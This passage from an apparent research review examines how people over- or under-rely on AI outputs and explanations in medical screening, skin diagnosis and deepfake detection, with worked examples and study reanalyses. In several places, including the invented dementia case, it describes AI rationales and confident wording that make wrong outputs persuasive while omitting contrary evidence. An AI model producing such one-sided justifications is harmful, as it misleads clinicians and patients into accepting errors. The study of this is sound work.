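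Finally, researchers need reference answers that don't depend on the model. Hotel reviews are convenient because crowd workers wrote the fake ones, so their origin is known. Reference answers are harder to get for medical cases. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had three experienced radiologists assess whether each of the AI's suggestions was correct. Three experts are better than one, but rating the suggestions directly may have made them more inclined to agree. In a speech study, experts could label the recordings before anyone runs the model.

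### Over-reliance, under-reliance and two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance only where the participant's unaided answer differs from the output. If the task has two possible answers, either her answer or the output must then be right. If the output is right, she should switch to it, and keeping her own answer is under-reliance. If the output is wrong, she should keep her answer, and switching is over-reliance.

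They summarise these outcomes in two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / right first answers where the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a participant who always recognised which answer was right would score 1 on both. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who ignored it would score the reverse.

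The broader definition of over-reliance used earlier, which Raees and Papangelis share, also includes cases where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because the AI did not change the participant's answer. Their narrower definition suits a test of an explanation's influence, while the broader one suits a safety audit, which measures how many wrong outputs people accept.

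### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Physicians make 100 unaided judgements about whether to refer someone, and the screener classifies the same recordings.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 58 | 12 |
| First answer wrong | 22 | 8 |

The physicians alone are right 70 times and the AI is right 80 times. Suppose, for simplicity, that the output-only group and the explanation group start with these same answers, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. The explanation can then affect only the 34 cases where the physicians and the AI disagree.

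| | Output only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected (RAIR) | 11 of 22 (50%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Right first answers kept (RSR) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Cases of under-reliance | 11 | 4 |
| Cases of over-reliance | 3 | 8 |
| Final answers that match the AI | 80 | 92 |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 80 |

Accuracy is the 58 cases that both got right, plus the answers corrected and the answers kept:

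output only: 58 + 11 + 9 = 78

with explanation: 58 + 18 + 4 = 80

Accuracy improved slightly, but over-reliance rose from 3 cases to 8, which a report of accuracy alone would not show. The broader definition also counts the 8 recordings that the physicians and the AI both got wrong. By that definition, physicians failed to correct 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes, up from 11.

The explanation comes out ahead only because there are more cases for it to help with. It corrects an extra 7 of the 22 answers where the AI alone was right and loses an extra 5 of the 12 where the physician alone was right. At a second site, with noisier recordings, the AI might be right only 60 per cent of the time, while the physicians still manage 70:

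| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 43 | 27 |
| First answer wrong | 17 | 13 |

If the physicians there behave in the same way, so that both ratios stay the same, their accuracy is

output only: 43 + 0.50 × 17 + 0.75 × 27 ≈ 72

with explanation: 43 + 0.82 × 17 + 0.33 × 27 ≈ 66

The explanation now lowers accuracy by about six points and leaves the physicians less accurate than they were without AI. With these ratios, it improves accuracy only where the cases that only the AI gets right outnumber those that only the physician gets right by at least 1.3 to 1. A hospital that knows only the headline accuracy from the first site can't work this out, so studies should publish every cell of both tables.

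### Following the AI more often or more wisely

An explanation can change how willing people are to follow the AI, how well they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, or both. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, gives each its own measure. Take the disagreements alone. Let H be the share of right outputs that participants adopt, which is RAIR, and F the share of wrong outputs that they adopt, which is 1 − RSR. The function z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

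sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means that participants adopt wrong outputs as readily as right ones. A positive c means they tend to keep their own answers, and a negative c means they tend to switch. The sensitivity that d′ measures is different from the sensitivity of a medical test, which is the share of people with a disease whom the test finds.

In the example, d′ falls from 0.67 with the output alone to 0.48 with the explanation, while c moves from 0.34 to −0.67. With the explanation, the physicians are much more willing to switch and, if anything, slightly worse at choosing when to switch. With only 12 wrong outputs in each disagreement set, a real study could not reliably detect such a small drop in d′, but it could detect the change in bias.

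These measures give a different picture of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment than their own account does. The researchers had 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. RAIR was higher with the highlights (38.9 per cent against 29.6), and the difference was just significant. RSR was lower (69.5 per cent against 71.9), but not significantly. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

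That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The reported test statistic implies that the true change in RSR could lie anywhere between a fall of about 10 points and a rise of about 5. People in the output-only group switched to the AI's answer in 29.6 per cent of cases when it was right and 28.1 per cent when it was wrong, so d′ was only about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues take this group's RSR of 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants mostly kept their own answers whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The highlights raised d′ to roughly 0.23, which is still close to guessing.

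The trade-off in the invented example also occurs in practice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Displays can also make people more willing to follow an output without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Many dementia screeners similarly combine sound with a transcript, and showing users that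 both point to the same result could have the same effect.

### Team accuracy

Researchers often ask whether a person with an AI does better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues make this their criterion for appropriate reliance:

accuracy of person with AI > the higher of (accuracy of person alone, accuracy of AI alone)

In the worked example, the AI alone scores 80 at the first site, so neither group passes, although the explanation group ties with it. At the second site, the physician scores 70, higher than the AI alone, and the output-only group passes with about 72.

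People working with an AI usually don't outperform the better of the two working alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse on average. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people shown highlights were right 56.3 per cent of the time, not significantly better than the 53.9 per cent they achieved unaided.

Whether a team can beat the AI alone depends heavily on the materials. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the AI in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by consulting her own judgement. No explanation could have helped a team clearly beat that AI. In a speech study, researchers can use the unaided judgements to detect this problem before they spend money on the main experiment.

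The criterion also does not show how the team reached its score. As Mishra and colleagues note, the same improvement can come from adopting right advice more often or from distinguishing right advice from wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats reliance and decision quality as separate measures. A hospital that must keep a physician in charge may also care less about whether the team beats the AI alone than about whether its physicians do better with the explanation than without it.

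### Unequal costs and the ideal user

Accuracy treats a missed patient and a needless referral as equally bad. Suppose that the 22 final errors in the output-only group were 6 missed patients and 16 needless referrals, and that the 20 errors with the explanation were 9 missed patients and 11 needless referrals. If a miss is five times as bad, the total costs are

output only: 6 × 5 + 16 = 46

with explanation: 9 × 5 + 11 = 56

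The explanation reduces the number of errors, but it increases the harm if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless referral. Researchers should agree on how to weight the two errors before they see the results, or show how the conclusion changes over a range of weights.

Once every outcome has a value, researchers can calculate how much a piece of information could be worth to an ideal user, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the best choice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about carrying an umbrella. A user loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so the ideal user takes it whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third.

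Say it rains on 20 days in 100. Without a forecast, she never takes the umbrella and loses 2,000 points. A forecast then picks out 25 days, including 15 of the rainy ones. She carries the umbrella on those 25 days and loses 500 points for the ten that are dry. She loses another 500 for getting wet on the other five rainy days. The forecast has saved her 1,000 points, or 10 a day. A forecast that only ever put the chance of rain at 10 or 30 per cent would not help her, even if it were perfectly accurate, because she would leave the umbrella at home either way.

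Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply this reasoning to explanations, beginning with the result that an explanation computed from the recording and the output contains no information beyond them. An ideal user who had both would therefore gain nothing from the explanation. Real listeners can gain because they miss things that an explanation can point out, such as a pattern of pauses. At most, an explanation could help them use everything in the recording.

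They propose measuring three quantities in turn:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal user would do with the case in front of her than if she knew only how common the condition was.
- The human-complementary value is how much of that improvement people's unaided decisions have not already captured.
- The behavioural value is how much people actually improve when they receive the explanation.

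In a demonstration with chest X-rays, the decision was whether to perform a biopsy. Finding the disease earned 1 point, an unnecessary biopsy earned 0, and no biopsy earned 0.5. An ideal user would earn about 0.12 points more per case with the patient's data than without it, a gain of roughly a quarter, so an explanation had room to help. By contrast, in a reanalysis of an experiment on the tone of product reviews, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already captured, and none raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that a pilot without explanations would have predicted this.

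Speech researchers could run the same kind of pilot. If pathologists' unaided severity grades already reflect nearly everything a recording reveals, a trial of explanations is unlikely to find a benefit. But estimating what an ideal user could learn requires many labelled cases, and with complex data such as images or recordings, the calculation can easily count chance patterns as information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman deal with this by grouping similar cases and checking the estimate on held-out data. Many speech datasets contain only a few hundred people, so such estimates would be rough.

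Guo and colleagues (2024) use the ideal user to find out why a team falls short. They object that over-reliance is usually defined in hindsight. A physician who knows that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and that she is right 60 per cent of the time, may be wise to follow it even in a case where it turns out to be wrong. They therefore define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI, and compare it with the ideal user's share. They then divide the shortfall into the part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and the part due to following it in the wrong cases.

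In the worked example, an ideal user who could settle all 34 disagreements from the recording would switch in 22 of them and score 92. The output-only group switched in 14. The best possible score with 14 switches is 84, since 8 of the AI's right answers would go unused. The group scored 78, so it lost 8 points by switching too rarely and 6 by switching in the wrong cases. The explanation group switched in 26 disagreements, for which the best possible score is 88, and scored 80. It lost 4 points by switching too often and 8 by switching in the wrong cases. The explanation brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal but made the choice of cases worse. These figures assume that the recording always contains enough evidence to settle a disagreement, which is optimistic for dementia.

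Bansal and others had people answer law school admission questions with an AI, and suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis separated how often people followed the AI from whether they followed it on the right questions. It confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust it less would not have fixed.

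### How many participants

Repeated judgements by one person resemble each other. A cautious physician will tend to override the AI on many recordings, so 50 judgements from her are less informative than one each from 50 physicians. The design effect estimates how many more judgements a study needs because of this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of relevant judgements per person, and ρ (rho) is how alike one person's judgements are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than judgements from different people, to 1, when they are identical.

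Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in RSR from 75 to 60 per cent. With the customary 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, they would need about 150 independent judgements in each group. But RSR uses only cases where the participant was right and the AI wrong, which in the worked example are 12 in every 100. If each participant judges 50 recordings, six are relevant. With ρ at 0.2,

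design effect = 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

judgements needed per group = 150 × 2 = 300

participants needed per group = 300 / 6 = 50

The study needs 100 physicians, each judging 50 recordings twice. Doubling the recordings would double each physician's work but reduce each group only from 50 physicians to 40, because the design effect would rise to 3.2. Most studies of explanations for clinicians are much smaller, so they may detect a large change in RAIR, for which there are more relevant cases, but miss a serious increase in over-reliance.

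The formula also does not account for variation between recordings. If all participants hear the same 50 recordings and the AI is wrong on ten, the result may depend on the peculiarities of those ten. Researchers can allow for both sources of variation by simulating the whole experiment. Kayser and colleagues set their sample size using a simulation based on pilot studies. In their experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 X-rays. Every participant used all four versions of the system, including one without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person's results across versions. They randomised the order and told participants that each version was a different AI, to keep experience with one version from affecting the next.

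### Anchoring, suspicion and uncertain labels

Asking people for an unaided judgement first may change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR. In ordinary use, a dispatcher may receive an alert before she has formed any view. Fogliato and others asked participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once, and others made their own first. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy or in the kinds of error they made. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study and found that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, so similar accuracy does not necessarily mean that people used the AI equally well.

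A speech experiment could include an extra group that sees the output immediately. Researchers can't calculate the ratios for that group, because they don't know what its members would have answered alone, but they can compare its final accuracy and how often it accepts wrong outputs with the results of the other groups. A large difference would mean that the ratios describe reliance in the clinic less accurately than reliance in the experiment.

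An unusual error rate can also distort the results. The AI in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. So many errors may make participants suspicious even without feedback, whereas a clinician whose system is right 95 times out of 100 might stop checking. Such an experiment would then overestimate RSR in real use. More realistic error rates again leave too few mistakes to analyse, since an AI with a 5 per cent error rate would make about one mistake in 20 recordings. Kayser and colleagues set accuracy at 70 per cent as a compromise.

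The recalculation for the second site in the worked example assumed that people behave the same way when the AI is less accurate. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) suggests they may not. It compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that only supplied analysis and one that argued the opposite case. Supplying only analysis reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI's performance was low, but not when it was high. Researchers could test an explanation at two error rates to see whether the ratios stay the same.

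The frequency of each condition can also matter. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue, with advice from a model that was either balanced or unbalanced across the diseases. The study used both ratios and recorded how often people chose each disease before and after the advice. The ratios alone would not show whether an explanation made people overlook the rarest disease.

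Uncertain labels are the hardest problem for speech. Suppose that the reference answers in the worked example are wrong for 5 of the 100 recordings, spread evenly. About four of the AI's 80 right outputs would then count as wrong, and one of its 20 wrong outputs would count as right. The researchers would count 23 outputs as errors, but four of these, or 17 per cent, would be correct. A physician who listened carefully and followed those four would appear to over-rely on the AI.

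Researchers can limit this by planting errors only for recordings with a well-established answer, such as those of patients whose diagnosis later tests confirmed. But this leaves out borderline patients, for whom a physician most needs help. Emotion labels usually record only what other listeners heard, so a participant who disagrees with one has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers can still measure how far an explanation moves people towards the system's label, but they can't call that movement over-reliance without good evidence that the label is wrong.

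## Over-trust in convincing explanations

A completely true explanation can still cause over-trust, because someone who checks it will find no errors even when the output it explains is wrong.

### True remarks about a wrong label

An invented case shows how this happens. A 74-year-old woman describes the Cookie Theft picture for a screening tool, which labels her recording "probable dementia" and displays this rationale:

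"The speaker paused for over two seconds before 'stool' and 'curtains', said 'thing' or 'stuff' five times, and never named the sink. These are signs of word-finding difficulty, which is common in Alzheimer's disease."

Every remark in the rationale about the recording is true, but the woman is healthy. The rationale omits that she spoke only Portuguese until she was fifty and still searches for the English names of household objects. It also omits that she told the story in order, noticed the water on the floor and explained why the mother had not seen the boy.

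A neurologist already knows that people with Alzheimer's disease pause before nouns and use vague words, so the reasoning seems right to her at once. She replays the moment before "stool", hears the pause and sees little need to listen to the rest. But healthy people pause too. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients and 40 per cent of healthy people speak in the way the rationale describes, and that 100 of every 1,000 people screened have dementia. The description then fits 60 patients and 360 healthy people, so the chance that someone it fits has dementia is

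60 / (60 + 360) ≈ 14 per cent.

The chance was 10 per cent before anyone heard her speak. The rationale reads like strong evidence but adds only four points.

The tool may also have reached its label in some other way. A language model asked to justify a label can usually find something in two minutes of speech that supports it. Given the label "healthy", it could have described the same woman's account as orderly. The neurologists in the study by Cui and colleagues generally found such text well supported by the recordings, even though about a third of the outputs were probably wrong.

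Confident wording can also lead to over-trust. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on answers that expressed certainty about 65 per cent of the time. The study estimated the risk of someone relying on a confident but wrong answer by multiplying such reliance rates by how often each model gave one. The risk was nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

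### The missing speech experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 on clinical screening, fake voices or phone scams appears to have tested whether people accept wrong speech AI outputs that come with fluent rationales. Among the dementia studies, Cui and colleagues did not record any decisions, Haghbin and colleagues used only correct outputs, and Xu, Kadambi and colleagues showed their raters the diagnosis.

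Research on fake voices has the same gap. For *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), 20 people rated explanations from a sample of 600, all for fake clips. The researchers told them every clip was fake, so no explanation could mislead them about whether a clip was real. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested a language model's warnings during a simulated phone scam in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. Every participant watched the same scam, so the study could not show how people respond to a false warning about an honest caller. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of fake videos with sound, lists detector explanations and appropriate reliance as topics for future research.

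The best evidence on over-trust therefore comes from images, written text and puzzles, and applying it to speech is an inference.

### Written and visual explanations of chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues ran their experiment on chest X-rays, not speech. The participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were correct in 70 per cent of cases and came with a heat map, a written explanation, both, or neither.

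The model wrote each explanation after choosing its finding, and the text depended partly on that choice. It had learned to write from real radiology reports, so its explanations had a radiologist's tone.

The study also varied how correct the explanations were, separately from the advice. Three radiologists rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. If the suggested finding was absent, they rated how correctly the explanation identified features that would be relevant to it. A wrong suggestion could therefore have a largely correct explanation, as in the invented dementia case. This rating is close to grounding, and Kayser and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness.

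They divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gives four combinations with the advice:

| AI's advice | Explanation | Their name for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | More correct | Convincing | Correct explanations generally raised accuracy |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map and 5.7 higher than with both |
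| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | With text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | Poor explanations, especially visual ones, generally helped people notice the error |

People tended to agree with text explanations, which is why text did best in the "confusing" cases and did harm in the "misleading" ones. Whether an explanation was correct made less difference to them when it was in words. Across all the wrong suggestions, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with text and a heat map together, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. The problem was not visible in the overall results, because the four displays did not differ significantly in accuracy when right and wrong suggestions were combined.

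The combined display worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice (the "convincing" and "revealing" cases). In those cases, the statistical model predicted 76.5 per cent accuracy with text alone, and the reported differences imply about 84 per cent with the combined display, 79 with the heat map and 77 with no explanation. When quality and advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 with the combined display, although the second result was not quite significant. People may have compared the text with the heat map and become suspicious when the two indicated different parts of the lung.

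Participants ranked the written explanations best on average and the heat maps worst, despite the danger of over-trusting the text. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Rushing does not explain why they accepted more errors with text, because they took 42.8 seconds per case with it, compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation. They evidently spent the extra time reading, but it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

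These differences are modest, and some were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the advantage of the combined display in the matching cases still was. The reference answers are also imperfect, because the three radiologists agreed only moderately on whether a finding was present (kappas between 0.45 and 0.50). Kayser and colleagues had removed the images on which one radiologist said "definitely present" and another "not present", so ordinary practice would include harder cases.

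### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a larger study by researchers at Columbia, MIT, Stanford and other institutions. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes separate experiments with lay people and primary care physicians.

The 623 lay participants decided whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without the AI, which misclassified two of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

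| What lay people received | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest overall gain because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, it would stop being an advantage once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time:

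6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58.

The accuracy of positive screening results can easily fall below that level. In the earlier primary care example, only 17 per cent were right. Nobody has tested whether patients would respond to a dementia screener as these participants responded to photographs. If they did, a written explanation would make them between four and five points less accurate on those positive results than the output alone would.

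The extra harm from written explanations was only just significant (p = 0.035), and the four displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. The explanations rarely contained made-up signs, but they tended to present ambiguous features as clear. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

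The 153 physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they received. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes expertise as a firewall with a weak point.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so a wrong suggestion could not have lowered their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied too much on the AI, but her accuracy would not have changed.

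A related problem is that the study's measure of deference does not separate deference from low skill. It classed people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 per cent chance of being right on each case would miss two cases in a row 78 per cent of the time (0.885 × 0.885), so most such physicians could count as deferential without having followed the AI at all. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and were more often classed as deferential. To separate deference from low skill, researchers would need to report how often each group switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

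*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT account of the study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 8.1 points more than with written explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). Written explanations had no clear benefit in this task, but the result does not show that they harm clinicians.

Other studies of expertise also had mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, professional tutors accepted 66 per cent of wrong AI labels, while lay people accepted 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Explanations can help specialists, though. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared AI support with and without explanations among 76 dermatologists.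 With explanations, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cancers and on harmless lesions) rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, but 20 of the 76 did worse.

In dementia screening, patients who receive a result at home are more like the lay participants than the physicians. *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (2026) found that clinicians saw a screening result as only a suggestion about whether to see a doctor, while patients and carers varied in how much they trusted it. The study recorded attitudes towards a possible system, not decisions about actual results.

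### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance, but only if it makes checking sufficiently easier than doing the task alone. If reading and testing the explanation takes as much effort as the original task, many people will accept the output without checking it.

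They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in large ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort. Another group received the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which was harder to follow. Their over-reliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone. When the display coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, each with about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be several per cent. In another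 experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers.

In the mazes, a wrong suggestion always came with a visibly wrong route. Many speech explanations don't expose errors this way. In the dementia example, the pause was quick to check and was real, but the label was still wrong. An explanation therefore has to be easy to check and likely to fail the check when the output is wrong.

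Suppose that 80 per cent of a screener's outputs are right, and that the remarks in its rationales are true for 95 per cent of right outputs and 90 per cent of wrong ones. After a neurologist has confirmed the remarks, the chance that the output is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 81 per cent.

In the mazes, a route that crossed no walls proved that the answer was right, but the neurologist's check has raised the probability that the dementia label is right by only one point. If hearing the pause makes her much more confident in the label, the quick check has contributed to over-trust.

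### Checking an explanation by ear

How much effort a speech explanation saves depends on the claims it makes. The times below are rough estimates for a two-minute recording.

| Claim | How to check it | Time | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A long pause at 0:42" | Replay that moment with a little context | About 10 seconds | Whether the pause is unusual for this speaker |
| "Said 'thing' five times" | Play five marked excerpts | Under a minute | Whether healthy speakers do this as often |
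| "The voice sounds artificial at 0:03" | Replay the excerpt | A few seconds | Whether a person can hear what the detector found |
| "The speech is monotonous throughout" | Listen to everything and compare it with similar speakers | Two minutes or more | What is normal for the speaker's age, language and mood |

Checking the claim about monotony takes at least as long as playing the recording. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, the claim should do little to reduce over-reliance, because a neurologist who listens to the whole recording might as well form her own judgement. A developer could make the claim easier to check by playing three short excerpts beside excerpts from healthy speakers of the same age. Random excerpts would be fairer, because the comparison would be misleading if the system chose the three flattest moments.

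Researchers studying fake voices can increasingly provide excerpts for people to replay. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) adapts a feature attribution method to show which moments in a recording influenced three recent detectors' outputs. A bank could use this method to play a suspicious half-second to a call-centre agent.

The agent may not hear anything wrong. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements and correctly identified 71.2 per cent of fake clips and 64.1 per cent of real ones. A machine detector stayed above 94.5 per cent in every condition. An agent who hears an ordinary voice when replaying a convincing fake might dismiss a correct warning, which is under-reliance, while one who expects fakes might hear something odd in a genuine voice. Müller's participants judged clips without a detector's explanation, so marked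 excerpts could still help, but developers cannot assume that replay is a reliable check.

### Judging before seeing the output

A simple remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared the two orders. When people saw the AI's judgement first, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 points higher among lay participants, which was not a significant difference, and 19 points higher among physicians who received written explanations. These figures are weak evidence because of the flaws in that measure. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, although the abstract reports that seeing the AI's judgement first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong.

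This remedy also takes time. Clinicians would need at least 33 hours of listening to judge 1,000 two-minute recordings unaided, which removes much of the benefit of automated screening. They could reserve this step for patients whose result would lead to a diagnosis or a refusal of further tests. Emergency dispatchers, however, cannot delay an alert to complete a form.

Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that make people think before accepting an output. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which these interventions reduced over-reliance but also made people less willing to follow correct outputs. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a clinic that let its staff choose the design might end up with a worse one.

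Some forcing functions may not work at all. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing. Participants given the one about assumptions judged the AI's work least accurately, below the group with no intervention, while those given "what if" questions judged it most accurately. Few of the differences in over-reliance were significant.

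Another approach is to divide the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an AI's two most likely answers. On questions where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, 61 per cent still adopted its suggestion. Other participants answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, and did not show the same over-reliance. A speech tool could similarly ask a pathologist to rate pauses, pitch and clarity separately before showing its severity grade. This would take longer, and nobody appears to have tested it with speech.

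### Showing evidence against the output

An explanation that supports only one answer leaves the reader to think of the objections. Tim Miller proposed an alternative, "evaluative AI", in which the system presents evidence for and against the possible decisions and the user weighs it. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) describes this proposal and reports a study in which eight physicians assessed explanations of diagnoses in patients who had briefly lost consciousness. One type of explanation gave the features that supported a diagnosis, another described what would have changed it, and a third explained why other diagnoses were unlikely. The study collected only the physicians' opinions of these explanations.

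More direct evidence comes from written questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though the latter increase was smaller than with explanations. A contradiction can warn readers that an answer may be wrong, and a language model that polishes its text until no contradiction remains could remove this warning.

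For the woman in the dementia example, the display could add that she told the story in order and grew up speaking another language. Better still, the model could write the strongest case for each label without knowing which one the classifier chose. If both cases were equally persuasive, the clinician would learn that the rationale alone could not justify the output. Clinicians would have more to read, and might doubt correct outputs more. The results for Kayser and colleagues' combined display suggest that clinicians may accept some extra complexity. Participants took 43.1 seconds per case with it, about seven seconds longer than with no explanation, but 40 per cent ranked it first, slightly more than chose text alone.

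### Withholding answers and training on errors

A system can also decline to answer when a recording is too noisy or too short. Orson Xu, lead author of the skin study, told Columbia's department that health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. No experiment appears to have measured how withholding speech outputs on poor audio affects reliance. Suppose that a screener is right for 85 per cent of 800 clear recordings and 60 per cent of 200 noisy ones. It makes 120 errors on the clear recordings and 80 on the noisy ones. If it answers only for the clear recordings, it avoids 40 per cent of its errors, but staff have to repeat or personally assess a fifth of the recordings.

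This would not help the woman in the dementia example, whose recording was clear. People might also trust the remaining outputs more because they assume the system has removed the doubtful ones. Patients with quiet voices or poor telephones would receive fewer answers, so a trial should record which patients receive no answer as well as how many errors the system avoids.

Training could teach people what the system's mistakes sound like. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every group practice that included feedback and some wrong suggestions before the main task, so their results do not show how much the training helped. *Fooling the Mind Twice* studied corrective feedback on fake videos and calls for new experiments that separate its effect from those of repeated exposure and memory of particular items. Those experiments would need to test people on new material, because people could recognise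 a clip from training without being able to detect a fake.

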